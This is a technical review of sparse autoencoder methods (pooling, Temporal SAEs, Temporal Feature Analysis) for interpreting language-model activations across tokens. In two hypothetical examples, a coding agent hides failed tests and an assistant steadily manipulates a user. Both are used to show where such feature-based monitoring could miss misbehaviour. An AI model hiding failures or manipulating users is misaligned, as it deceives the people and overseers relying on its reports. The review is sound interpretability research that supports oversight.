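*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) was more favourable. It summed each feature over all tokens and converted the total to on or off. The resulting features outperformed both word counts and probes on the model's hidden states, but Kantamneni and colleagues point out that those probes used only one token. In their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues note that both of these papers tried pooling,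 so pooling alone cannot explain why they disagree. Resolving the disagreement would require a comparison with the same model, data, feature selection and classifier.

The evidence on new kinds of text is also mixed. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found that features handled prompts in other languages and encodings better than raw activations did. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes often generalised worse. For example, a feature for the phrase "living room" was nearly perfect in English but did not fire on the French translation. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts.

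A probe on raw activations is therefore the better starting point for a property that someone can define and label in advance, as Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend. *Position* (2025) argues that SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts nobody has thought to look for.

### Describing whole responses

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used pooling for this kind of discovery. They ran each document through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and took the maximum of each of its 65,536 SAE features. The reader does not have to be the model that wrote the text. To compare two sets of responses, they counted how many documents each feature fired in and looked for the largest differences. They found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models. Having a language model look for the differences directly cost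 two to eight times as much.

The features also worked well for search. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary text-embedding search returned a document about repetition, while the pooled features found one that repeated itself. Repetition only shows across several words, but the reader model's activations reflect the preceding text, and the SAE happened to have a feature for repetitive output. Pooling works well in cases like this, where single activations already represent a property of the span. In comparisons between models, though, the features tended to suggest narrow differences, such as asking a clarifying question, while a language model suggested broader ones, such as flawed reasoning. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) pooled features over much longer transcripts, of agents playing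 the board game Diplomacy.

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order, extracting features only after each text has been reduced to one vector. The data are pairs of chatbot responses, with a label for the one a person preferred. An embedding model turns each whole response into a vector, and an SAE learns to reconstruct the difference between the two vectors in a pair. The SAE has only 32 features, about four of which are active for each pair.

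These features describe entire responses. On LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbots, refusing the request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. Across seven datasets, the features improved on chance at predicting preferences by 84% as much as the full embeddings did, and by 67% as much as a model trained for the task. Where people had explained their choice, 60% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive ones.

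This is a good result for such a small dictionary, but the features describe the text rather than the internal state of the model that wrote it. The same is true of a reader model's features when a different model wrote the text. Movva and colleagues also excluded questions with a correct answer, partly because embeddings are unlikely to encode whether a response is right.

### What pooling cannot repair

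Pooling repairs flicker, such as the flicker of "legal text" in the lease, but it cannot recover a feature that the SAE dropped on every token, such as the topic in the ten-token example.

Except for last-token pooling, the rules also ignore the order of the codes. Suppose one agent runs its tests and then edits the source code, and another does the reverse. If the same features fire at the same strengths in both spans, the pooled codes are identical. The model's activations may differ between the spans, since each depends on earlier tokens, but the pooled codes reflect that difference only if some token-level feature represents it.

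The dictionary itself is the larger obstacle. The SAE is trained to reconstruct single activations, so it learns a feature for a concept only if that feature helps with reconstruction. For example, an agent's progress reports might become slightly more optimistic each time. The SAE may have features for optimism and for progress reports, but it will have none for the trend if no single activation represents it. A classifier could learn to detect the trend from codes pooled separately for each report, but someone would first have to think of the trend and label examples. Even then, the classifier might learn a surface cue, as the Anthropic classifiers did with academic formatting.

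## Training features to stay steady across neighbouring tokens

Pooling cannot recover a topic that the SAE dropped at every token, so the fix has to be made earlier, when the dictionary is trained. One option is to add a loss term that rewards some features for staying steady from one token to the next, as *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) does. Its SAE still encodes one activation at a time, so it can replace a token-level SAE without other changes.

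### The slowness principle

The idea comes from research on vision. When someone watches a zebra graze, the scene hardly changes, but receptors in the eye switch between light and dark whenever the stripes move. The zebra's presence is the slowly changing part of the signal and also the useful part. In *Learning invariance from transformation sequences* (1991), Földiák trained a network on sequences of patterns that shifted position, and it learned to recognise a pattern wherever it appeared.

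Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow feature analysis*, turned this into an optimisation problem. Given a changing input $x(t)$, the task is to find functions $y_i(t) = g_i(x(t))$ that change as slowly as possible:

$$\text{minimise } \left\langle \left(\frac{dy_i}{dt}\right)^2 \right\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle y_i \rangle = 0,\;\; \langle y_i^2 \rangle = 1,\;\; \langle y_i y_j \rangle = 0 \text{ for } j < i$$

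The angle brackets denote averages over time. Wiskott notes in *Estimating Driving Forces of Nonstationary Time Series with Slow Feature Analysis* that the constraints rule out the trivial solution of a constant output, which is perfectly slow but carries no information.

Suppose three tokens from the lease are followed by three from the recipe. A signal for "legal text" could be 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, and a signal for a word type that alternates could be 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The legal signal changes by 2 once in five steps, so its average squared change is 4/5 = 0.8. The other signal changes by 2 at every step, so its average is 4, and the method would choose the legal signal first.

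Each function $g_i$ computes its output from the input at a single moment. Averaging over time would also produce a slow output, but *Slow Feature Analysis (SFA)*, an introduction from Ruhr University Bochum, calls that "cheap but useless". Temporal SAEs also encode one token at a time, without averaging, so any steadiness has to come from the features they learned.

### Two groups of features

Bhalla and colleagues start by assuming that people produce language using high-level variables $h_t$, such as meaning and intent, which do not depend on the particular word, and low-level variables $l_t$, such as a word's grammatical gender, which do. The language model's activation $x_t$ encodes both.

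They then assume temporal consistency, meaning that any two tokens in a sequence have similar high-level variables, $h_t \approx h_{t'}$. They also assume that the variables form a hierarchy, in which $h_t$ alone can reconstruct the activation to within an error $\epsilon$, and $l_t$ supplies the rest. The first assumption is too strong for a long document that changes subject, but the standard method applies it only to adjacent tokens.

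The first 20% of the dictionary, about 3,300 of 16,384 features, forms the high-level group. It serves as the inner dictionary of a two-level Matryoshka SAE, whose reconstruction loss is written $\mathcal{L}_{\text{matr}}$ below. The new part is a contrastive loss, a term that makes matching examples similar and mismatched ones different. A training batch contains $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens, shuffled so that the pairs come from many texts. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the high-level code of the later token in pair $i$, and let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between $z_t^{(i)}$ and $z_{t-1}^{(j)}$. The contrastive loss is

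$$C = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left( \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}} \right)$$

The left-hand fraction is large, and the loss therefore small, when each token's code resembles that of its true predecessor more than it resembles the other candidates in the batch. The right-hand fraction makes the same comparison in the other direction, from each predecessor to its successor. Training minimises this term together with the reconstruction loss:

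$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, C + \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{matr}}\big(x_t^{(i)}\big)$$

The weight $\alpha$ is 1 in the main experiments. The low-level features have no such term and are free to change at every token.

To see why a constant code does badly, take a batch of two pairs, one from the lease and one from the recipe:

| High-level codes | Similarity within a text | Similarity between texts | Contrastive loss |
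|---|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1.39 |
| Steady within each text, different between them | 1 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Different at every token | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |

When all codes are the same, each fraction in the loss is 1/2, which is chance level. A constant code therefore scores as badly as one that shares nothing from token to token. If the loss penalised only differences between neighbours, a constant code would minimise that term, and only the reconstruction error would penalise it.

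Bhalla and colleagues also derive a linear approximation to the contrastive loss, which they suggest as a possible replacement. Up to a constant, it is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_{ii} + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}$$

or the average similarity over all combinations minus the average similarity of the true pairs. A code that is equally similar across all texts gains nothing. In a corpus that is almost entirely English, an "English" feature would therefore get little help from this term, however long it stays on. The loss favours features that are steady within a text and also set it apart from other texts.

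### Reconstruction and smoothness

Bhalla and colleagues trained their SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using text from the Pile, with an average of 20 active features per token. They compared these SAEs with BatchTopK SAEs and with Matryoshka SAEs that had the same 20:80 split but no contrastive term. The Matryoshka comparison is more informative because it isolates the effect of that term.

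Their main measure of smoothness looks at the features that fire at least once in a text. For each one, it finds the largest change between adjacent tokens, relative to how much the activation itself changed:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n'} \sum_{i=1}^{n'} \max_t \frac{|f_i(x_t) - f_i(x_{t-1})|}{\|x_t - x_{t-1}\|_2}$$

Here $n'$ is the number of such features. The final score averages $\Delta$ over many texts, and lower values mean smoother features. The results for Gemma 2 2B were:

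| SAE | Variance explained | Explanation score | Smoothness, all features | First 20% | Other 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Matryoshka | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| BatchTopK | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.13 | – | – |

The contrastive term had almost no effect on reconstruction. The effect was also small on Pythia-160M, where the dictionary explained 0.94 of the variance against 0.95 for both baselines, though the explanation score fell slightly, to 0.81 from 0.83 and 0.85. The dictionary as a whole is no smoother than a BatchTopK SAE. The high-level features became steadier and the low-level ones less steady, so the term mostly separated slowly changing signals from quickly changing ones.

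This measure records only the largest jump, so it is a poor test for flicker. A feature with strengths 0, 3, 3, 3 and one with strengths 0, 3, 0, 3 get the same score if the activation changes by the same amount at each step. Another measure in the paper compares fast variation with slow variation by repeatedly averaging neighbouring values. It gave 3.85 for the Temporal SAE's high-level group and 7.94 for the Matryoshka SAE's, which is better evidence of steadiness. A third measure, based on the frequencies in each feature's signal, gave nearly the same result for both (0.75 against 0.77).

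Although its features were steadier, the Temporal SAE did not reduce absorption, the problem that switched off the "legal text" feature at "the" in the lease. Its mean absorption fraction was 0.24, compared with 0.22 for the Matryoshka SAE, a small difference given a standard deviation of 0.16.

### Subject, source and part of speech

Smooth features are useful only if they represent something worth tracking. Bhalla and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They trained probes on the codes of each question's last tokens to predict the question's subject (such as European history), which question a token came from, and that token's part of speech. The paper calls these semantics, context and syntax.

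With probes limited to between 1 and 20 features, the Temporal SAE clearly beat both baselines on subject and source question, and roughly matched them on part of speech. Results were similar on Wikipedia and on a collection of web pages. When the researchers probed the two groups of features separately, the high-level group held more information about subject and source. Both groups held about the same amount of information about part of speech, so the separation is incomplete.

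The source-question test is close to the training task, because the contrastive loss trains the SAE to capture which tokens belong together and the probe tests nearly the same thing on new text. Better prediction of the subject is stronger evidence, since the SAE was trained without subject labels and the loss treats two questions on European history as different texts.

Variations on the method help to show which of these gains depend on which choices. The table gives the change from the standard Temporal SAE on Pythia-160M, using probes with five features:

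| Change to the method | Subject | Source question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair with a random earlier token, fewer than 25 back | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Make half the features high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Make a tenth of the features high-level | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Penalise differences between neighbours, without contrast | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

Pairing more distant tokens made it much easier to identify the source question, but did not help identify the subject. The extra information seems to concern what distinguishes one text from another, which can include its topic but also its format or a recurring name. If pairing distant tokens simply brought out meaning, both scores should have risen.

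The last variation replaces the contrastive loss with the squared difference $\|z_t - z_{t-1}\|_2^2$. It did worse on both subject and source, as expected if much of the contrastive loss's benefit comes from the contrast with other texts. More features fired than in the standard version, so they did not collapse into a constant code. They were also less smooth by the paper's main measure, which is odd because the new loss penalises change. The penalty may have been too weak relative to the reconstruction loss.

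### Four texts joined together

Bhalla and colleagues also joined four unrelated texts: a biology question, a letter from Charles Darwin, a Wikipedia article on *Animal Farm* and a question about abelian groups. They then plotted the eight most active features of the Gemma Temporal SAE. Different features switched on and off near the boundaries between texts and stayed fairly steady within each text. For example, a feature labelled "historical literature and academic writing" was active during the *Animal Farm* article. Some features rose and fell with each answer option in the biology question.

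In a second example, the input went from Newton's *Principia* in Latin to a genetics question and then to the Bhagavad Gita. The Matryoshka SAE's top features fluctuated throughout and did not distinguish the three texts. They included features for sentence endings and for the word "the".

A few Temporal SAE features kept firing after their text had ended. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the language model's activations still contained information from the earlier text. This is plausible, because the encoder has no memory and responds only to the current activation. But training for steadiness could also have made some features less selective, and the plot can't distinguish the two explanations. The joins between texts are also much sharper than most changes within a real document, so a conversation that drifts from a refund to a complaint about the refund would be a harder test.

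### Preference data and response length

The researchers then used the features to study HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of paired chatbot responses in which people marked which response in each pair they preferred. They averaged each feature over each response, as in mean pooling, and looked for the largest differences between rejected and chosen responses in the harmlessness data.

Several features that were stronger in rejected responses were obviously related to harm, such as "crime and malicious activities" and "violent or aggressive behavior descriptions". Others were not, including "legal and formal language", "quotes and speech" and "transition words and phrases". Bhalla and colleagues suspected that these features tracked response length. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, rejected responses averaged 49.2 tokens and chosen ones 37.8, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They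 explain that annotators often had to choose between a harmful answer and a short, irrelevant one, and consistently preferred the short one. A model trained on these choices might learn to give short, unhelpful replies.

This is a useful discovery about the dataset, but a person had to infer length from "transition words", and anyone who had thought of length could have counted tokens. The list of the 15 largest differences also contained "phone numbers" and "the word the", so it was not limited to broad concepts. The paper compares these results with features from a public Matryoshka SAE, such as "specific bicycle components", which seem irrelevant to harm. That SAE came from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs and descriptions of their features. It has around twice as many features, which Bhalla and colleagues describe elsewhere in the paper as much more specific. The comparison therefore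 cannot show how much of the improvement came from the contrastive loss.

### Steering with steady features

Steering usually acts on every token, so a feature trained to stay on for many tokens should suit it better than one that normally fires on a single word. Bhalla and colleagues compared 30 features of a Gemma Temporal SAE with similarly described features in their own Matryoshka SAE and the public one. They set each feature to strengths from 10 to 15,000, and Llama 3.3 70B graded the resulting text from 0 to 3 for whether it contained the concept and for whether it was coherent.

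The Temporal SAE gave the best trade-off between the two grades. When the researchers turned up its feature for medical case reports, Gemma wrote about a 42-year-old smoker with abnormal chest X-rays. Gemma produced a long string of repeated digits when they turned up the matching Matryoshka feature to the same strength. The Temporal SAE's features also worked over a wider range of strengths, so they needed less tuning.

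Some of this advantage may come from the choice of features. The paper numbers high-level features first, so at least seven of the Temporal SAE features in the test are low-level. At least 14 of the Matryoshka counterparts lie outside the corresponding inner group. The Matryoshka tests therefore used narrower features more often, and steering with narrow features may be more likely to make a model repeat itself. Comparing only features from the first 20% of each dictionary would better isolate the effect of the contrastive loss.

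### What steadiness leaves out

Luo and colleagues object that the researcher has to decide in advance which features should carry lasting information. The variations above support this objection, since raising the high-level share from 20% to 50% noticeably changed the probe results. The method also has only one group of slow features, although a sentence's subject and a document's language last for very different lengths of time. Bhalla and colleagues propose adding levels for paragraphs and whole books, which would use more memory. In Luo and colleagues' method, each feature instead has its own learned timescale.

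Training features to stay steady may favour a text's topic over the behaviour in it, which is a more serious problem for anyone interested in strategy or intent. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) describes a similar problem in video models trained to predict how a dot moves across a noisy background, without reconstructing the image. The models located the dot well when the noise changed in every frame. They failed when the noise stayed fixed within each video but differed between videos, probably because the background alone was enough to match frames from the same video.

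Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, found the same failure in a second kind of contrastive model, trained on real footage of a pendulum. They fixed it by comparing each frame with others from the same video instead of with frames from different videos. Because the background was then the same in every comparison, it no longer helped distinguish the frames, and the models had to represent the motion.

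Temporal SAEs compare across texts, like the models that failed. Suppose a coding agent works on tax software for several hundred steps and begins to hide failed tests halfway through. The transcript is about tax throughout and most others are not, so the contrastive loss rewards a feature for tax. The change in behaviour affects only one boundary between tokens and may do little to distinguish the transcript from others. Comparing tokens within the transcript would bring out the change but discourage features for anything that stays true throughout, including a strategy the agent follows from start to finish.

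The analogy with video is limited because a Temporal SAE must also reconstruct its input. In the dot experiments, models trained to reconstruct the frames still found the dot against a fixed background, unless the noise was very strong. Information about behaviour could likewise remain in the dictionary, even if the contrastive loss does not move it into the high-level group. Bhalla and colleagues' experiments leave this open. They count intent among the high-level variables, but their probes test only subject, source and part of speech, and most of the features they used for steering are topics such as vaccines, patents and cryptography.

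It is also unclear whether high-level features should be steady at all. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, observe that conceptual features in token-level SAEs often fire at scattered positions. A feature for politeness might fire on "please" and then on "thank you" 40 tokens later. The SAE itself may cause some of this scatter, since the signals that Luo and colleagues measured often outlasted a feature's firing, though some faded quickly. If a concept does come and go, a loss on adjacent tokens penalises its feature each time it switches on or off. Der and colleagues instead use an average over the whole turn, which is the same however the firings are spaced.

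## Separating what the context predicts from what is new

The SAE that Bhalla and colleagues train reads one activation at a time, so it has to detect again at every token of the lease that the text is legal. *Priors in Time* proposes a method that first rebuilds as much of the current activation as it can from the preceding ones, then gives an SAE only the remainder. The rebuilt part should contain lasting facts about the text, so the SAE can use its active features for what the current token adds. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers often split a signal into a slow part that recent history predicts and a fast part that is new.

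The November 2025 version of the paper calls this method Temporal Feature Analysis, and the ICLR 2026 version renames it "Temporal SAE". Bhalla and colleagues use the same name for a quite different method published at the same conference, so the older name avoids confusion.

### Attention first, then a sparse code

Temporal Feature Analysis treats each activation as the sum of a predictable part and a novel part, both built from the same dictionary $D$:

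$$x_t \approx D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}$$

To get the predictable code $z_{p,t}$, the method first computes a list of feature strengths for every token, $u_s = \mathrm{ReLU}(D^\top x_s)$, with no limit on how many are on. An attention layer then compares the current token's list with each earlier one and takes a weighted average of the earlier lists. In the usual notation for attention, leaving out scaling constants, this is

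$$z_{p,t} = \sum_{s<t} a_{ts}\, V u_s, \qquad a_{ts} = \frac{e^{(Q u_t)\cdot(K u_s)}}{\sum_{r<t} e^{(Q u_t)\cdot(K u_r)}}$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are learned matrices. The weights $a_{ts}$ are positive and add up to one.

The novel code comes from a standard TopK or BatchTopK encoder, written $\sigma$, applied to the remainder:

$$z_{n,t} = \sigma\big(D^\top (x_t - D z_{p,t})\big)$$

Training adjusts the dictionary and the attention layer together to minimise

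$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\|x_t - D(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t})\big\|_2^2 + \lambda\, \mathcal{R}(z_{n,t})$$

The sparsity penalty applies only to the novel code, so the predictable code can use as many features as it likes.

In the lease example, suppose the dictionary has only two features, "legal text" with direction (1, 0) and "the word *the*" with direction (0, 1), and the SAE can activate only one per token. The next token is "the", with activation (3, 4). A standard SAE keeps "the word *the*" at strength 4 and loses the legal component. Now suppose the attention layer puts half its weight on "tenant" (3, 0) and half on "shall" (3, 1), and passes their codes on unchanged. The predictable code is then (3, 0.5), which leaves a remainder of (0, 3.5). The SAE uses its one active feature for "the word *the*" at strength 3.5, and the two parts add up to exactly the original activation, (3, 4).

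The term "predictable" slightly overstates what the first part captures. The current activation supplies the query $Q u_t$, so it helps determine which earlier tokens count. The layer therefore finds the part of the current activation that resembles the past, which is easier than forecasting the activation from earlier ones alone.

The method also keeps a weaker form of the independence assumption that *Priors in Time* criticises in ordinary SAEs. The full codes can be correlated across tokens, but the loss still treats the novel codes as independent draws from one distribution. The paper acknowledges that one could reasonably dispute this assumption. New information tends to arrive in bursts. When a story moves to a new place, for example, several sentences in a row may introduce people and objects that the earlier text gave no hint of.

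### What each part contributes

The researchers trained the method and several ordinary SAEs on a billion activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, collected on text from the Pile. They also trained the attention layer without an SAE. The table gives the results from the ICLR version of the paper for three kinds of text.

| Text | Error: BatchTopK | Error: attention alone | Error: full method | Variance explained: BatchTopK | Variance explained: attention alone | Variance explained: full method |
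|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple stories | 0.152 | 0.34 | 0.139 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Web pages | 0.139 | 0.36 | 0.139 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Code | 0.149 | 0.38 | 0.152 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

The full method reconstructs about as well as a BatchTopK SAE. That is a modest result, since it has a whole dense code to work with in addition to its sparse one. (Error and variance explained don't add up to one here, apparently because the error is relative to the full size of the activations, including their average.)

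The predictable part makes up between 74% and 81% of the reconstruction by norm, meaning the length of the vectors. *Priors in Time* points out that this agrees with its earlier finding that context accounts for up to 80% of the variance in an activation. But norm and variance are different quantities, and on variance the order reverses:

| Text | Predictable part's share of the norm | Variance explained by the predictable part alone | Variance explained by the novel part alone |
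|---|---|---|---|
| Simple stories | 76% | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Web pages | 81% | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Code | 74% | 0.14 | 0.65 |

For example, in a series of numbers that stays between 95 and 105, the constant 100 accounts for nearly all of the size and none of the variation. Some of the predictable part may likewise be an offset that barely changes from one text to the next. The paper's interpretation is that a slowly changing contextual signal dominates the average while the novel part follows the changes. Both interpretations fit these two tables, so "80% of the norm" shouldn't be taken to mean that 80% of the information comes from context.

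Better evidence that the predictable part follows the context comes from the comparison with the slow and fast parts of the signal, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Code | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Three standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

The clean separation is partly a result of the design, because a weighted average over earlier tokens smooths out fast variation whatever the tokens contain. The standard SAEs do no averaging, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 0.75 a simple running average would have achieved.

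### Fifty stories with sudden turns

To test whether the slow part corresponds to anything a reader would recognise, the researchers started with events in stories. They gave GPT-5 three examples and had it write 50 stories, most under 150 tokens, with abrupt changes. In one, two girls are counting stars in a field when one opens a laptop and starts typing Python. GPT-5 also marked where each event began and ended, and the researchers checked that the boundaries looked sensible.

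They then computed a code for every token, subtracted the average code, and measured the cosine similarity between pairs of tokens. If a code tracks events, tokens from the same event should have similar codes and tokens from different events should not. The predictable code showed this pattern far more strongly than the novel code or the standard SAEs. A constant offset can't explain the result, because the researchers had subtracted the average.

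Distance might explain some of the similarity between tokens in the same event, since they are usually close together and neighbouring tokens average over nearly the same past. But distance alone would make similarity fade gradually, whereas the similarity maps show blocks with visible edges near the event boundaries. The attention weights also form blocks, which suggests that the layer draws mostly on the current event instead of averaging over everything so far. The attention-only version produced blocks too, though less clearly, so much of the event structure seems to come from the attention layer and not from training it alongside an SAE.

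Adding random noise to the activations made the blocks coarser, with small events merging into larger ones. According to the paper, this suggests that the code represents events at several scales. Reconstruction also degraded more slowly than with standard SAEs, which explained almost none of the variance at some noise level.

These boundaries are easy to detect. A change from a moonlit field to a Python loop alters the vocabulary, punctuation and layout, and any code that responds to one of those could detect the boundary. The researchers also looked at ordinary children's stories, where clusters of predictable codes seemed to match smaller events such as going into a shop or wrapping a present. The evidence for this match is a few examples that the researchers judged by eye.

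### Garden-path sentences

The first test used events, which concern meaning, so the second tests grammar with what linguists call garden-path sentences. In "The old man the boat", most people first read "the old man" as a person, then have to start again because "man" is the verb and "the old" are the crew. GPT-5 wrote 50 of these sentences and 50 controls in which a changed word or an added comma removed the ambiguity, as in "The sailors man the boat".

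For each sentence, the researchers averaged the codes separately over the subject, verb and object, then compared the averages. They reasoned that the model has to keep both readings open until the object appears. The similarity between verb and subject should therefore be about the same in the ambiguous sentence as in the control, and the verb should be more similar to the object than to the subject. The predictable code gave nearly the same scores for both kinds of sentence, while the scores of the novel code and the standard SAEs changed a good deal. In individual sentences, clustering the predictable codes also grouped the words according to the correct reading, while the clusters from standard SAEs followed the misleading one.

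This is the least convincing of the four tests. A code that ignored the ambiguity would also give the same scores with and without it. An average over earlier tokens would probably do this, because replacing "old" with "sailors" changes only one of the tokens in the average. The activation at "man" depends only on "The old man", so the code there can't reflect a reading that only "the boat" makes necessary. Any grouping of the verb with the object must come from the codes at the later words, and it is hard to tell from a cosine similarity whether those codes represent the grammar or just share more context.

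A stronger design would hold the words constant and vary only the reading. For instance, one could put the same ambiguous sentence after an introduction about elderly sailors and after one about an elderly man, then check whether the code at "man" changes.

### A grid hidden in a list of words

The November 2025 version has a third test, which the ICLR version leaves out. It uses a task from earlier work on how language models pick up structure from a prompt. The researchers placed nine unrelated words, such as "apple" and "car", on a 3×3 grid. They then took a random walk of 500 tokens from neighbour to neighbour and wrote down each word. After enough of this list, Gemma 2 2B begins to predict neighbours of the last word. The grid is random, so the model must have inferred it from the list rather than learned it in training.

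The activations showed the grid when plotted in the two dimensions that best revealed it. The predictable codes also showed it clearly, but the novel codes and the standard SAEs showed it only partly. This test avoids the problem of vocabulary because the same nine words occur throughout, and the test depends on which ones occur next to each other.

It is also the only test that checks whether the language model uses the information. The researchers took the activation at the last token and replaced its position on the grid, as represented in a given code, with that of another word. If the edit works, the model should start predicting the other word's neighbours. *Priors in Time* reports that edits to the predictable code worked for four of the nine words. The main text states that no other code allowed such edits, but the appendix reports that two of those four words also responded to edits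 of the novel code. That leaves two of the nine words for which only the predictable code worked. This is some evidence of a causal role, but it comes from one small model and one artificial task. The edit also doesn't identify a feature that means "near *apple*", because it changes the position of a whole vector in a plot.

### The path of a conversation

In the last test, the researchers ran the first 350 tokens of each of 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset, through the version of Gemma 2 2B that Google trained for chat. The dictionaries came from the base model, so this also tests whether the method carries over to the chat model. Most excerpts contain only one exchange, and none has more than four turns.

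They drew the codes in two dimensions using UMAP, a technique that tries to keep similar points close together. In the predictable codes, user and assistant tokens formed separate groups, and positions ran smoothly from early to late. The other codes mixed the speakers more and had no clear order. To put a number on this, the paper follows one conversation through the plot and computes its tortuosity, which measures how much a path winds (lower is straighter):

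| Code | Tortuosity, one conversation |
|---|---|
| Raw activations | 24.8 |
| ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs | 32.2, 29.1, 26.5 |
| Novel | 30.0 |
| Predictable | 2.0 |

One of the children's stories gave a similar contrast, with 2.8 for the predictable code and 76.9 for the raw activations. *Priors in Time* connects this to temporal straightening, a finding from brain recordings that the path of neural activity becomes straighter as a person follows a story or a video. A straighter path may make the next moment easier to predict.

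We would expect averaging to produce a straight path, though. Adding one token to a plain average of 100 others moves the average by about 1%, so it can't zigzag, even if the tokens are random. The smooth order from early to late tokens may have the same cause. The separation of speakers is more interesting because it has to hold across a sudden change at the turn boundary, but attention could achieve it simply by picking out whatever marks the start of the current turn. Who is speaking is a property of the whole turn, and ordinary SAEs do represent it less cleanly, but it is very different from what the speaker is trying to do.

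All four tests use short inputs, the longest being the 500-token walk. An agent's transcript can run to many thousands of tokens, and an attention layer that handles a two-paragraph story well may not handle a transcript that long.

### Lasting information without readable features

The method's drawback is that it puts the lasting information in the part that is hardest to interpret. In an SAE, a reader can look up the few features that are active and read their descriptions. The predictable code has thousands of nonzero entries at each token, and the paper doesn't describe them. It instead shows similarities, clusters and plots, from which a reader can tell that something changed between two tokens but not what the code represents at either one.

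The researchers ran the novel code through the standard tools for describing SAE features and found readable features in four categories: optimism, manipulation, universities and slang. The manipulation feature might be of limited use for monitoring, because the novel code holds what is new at each token. If an assistant manipulated a user steadily over a long conversation, the method would tend to move that signal into the predictable part as soon as the context made it expected. The feature might fire when the manipulation starts and then stop firing, much as a change-based "English" feature would fire only when the language changes.

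The predictable code may be easier to interpret through the few independent directions it uses than through its individual dictionary entries. Although both codes share one dictionary, on Gemma they came to use mostly different entries, about 2,000 for the predictable code and 8,000 for the novel one. The predictable code's effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions it uses, was only about 20 to 30 over a text, compared with around 400 for the novel code, so many of the predictable code's entries vary together. However, the directions may differ from text to text, and each one may not have a single meaning.

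### Two parts competing for one signal

The loss depends only on the sum of the predictable and novel parts, so different splits between them can give the same reconstruction. The novel part dominates early in training, because reconstructing an activation is easier than predicting it. Prediction improves as the dictionary improves, and after a chaotic phase the predictable part carries most of the signal. In some runs, the novel part then suddenly took over again and left the predictable part useless. This was rare on Gemma but frequent on Llama 3.1 8B, where switching the novel encoder from TopK to BatchTopK fixed it.

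*Priors in Time* suggests splitting the loss so that each part has its own job:

$$\big\|x_t - D z_{p,t}\big\|_2^2 + \big\|(x_t - D z_{p,t}) - D z_{n,t}\big\|_2^2$$

The left-hand term rewards the predictable part for explaining as much as it can alone, and the right-hand term rewards the novel part for explaining the rest. The suggestion is based on the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, which also alternates between predicting and correcting. The researchers describe the suggestion as future work and say they did little tuning of the current version.

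This instability also casts doubt on the suggestion that deeper layers discard context. The method works best around the middle of a model, and in a deeper layer of Llama the novel part explained most of the signal, which the paper calls "a feature, not a bug". But the same thing happens in failed runs, and Llama was the model on which runs often failed. Training with the split loss at both depths would help distinguish the two explanations. The other Llama results broadly match those on Gemma, but they come from dictionaries that had not finished training.

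### A billion extra parameters

Luo and colleagues later trained Temporal Feature Analysis themselves to compare it with their simpler recurrent design, in which each feature has its own memory. With 16,384 features, they found that the attention layer adds about 1.07 billion parameters. This matches the size of four square matrices with 16,384 rows each ($4 \times 16{,}384^2$), and an attention layer usually has four matrices. The recurrent design adds one parameter per feature, or about 16,000 in total.

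On Pythia-160M, the autoencoder is almost seven times the size of the model it is meant to interpret. This renews the concern that an autoencoder with access to other positions may be a second opaque network. It could probably be made much smaller. *Priors in Time* reports that shrinking the matrices inside the attention layer gave similar reconstruction. With an internal width of 512, for example, the four matrices would have about 34 million parameters in total.

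Luo and colleagues also found worse reconstruction. They trained every method on the same number of tokens, with about 20 active features per token in the sparse code. They then let the decoder read only the largest entries of each code:

| Entries the decoder can read | Pythia-160M: Temporal Feature Analysis | Pythia-160M: recurrent design | Gemma 2 2B: Temporal Feature Analysis | Gemma 2 2B: recurrent design |
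|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| 320 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| All | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

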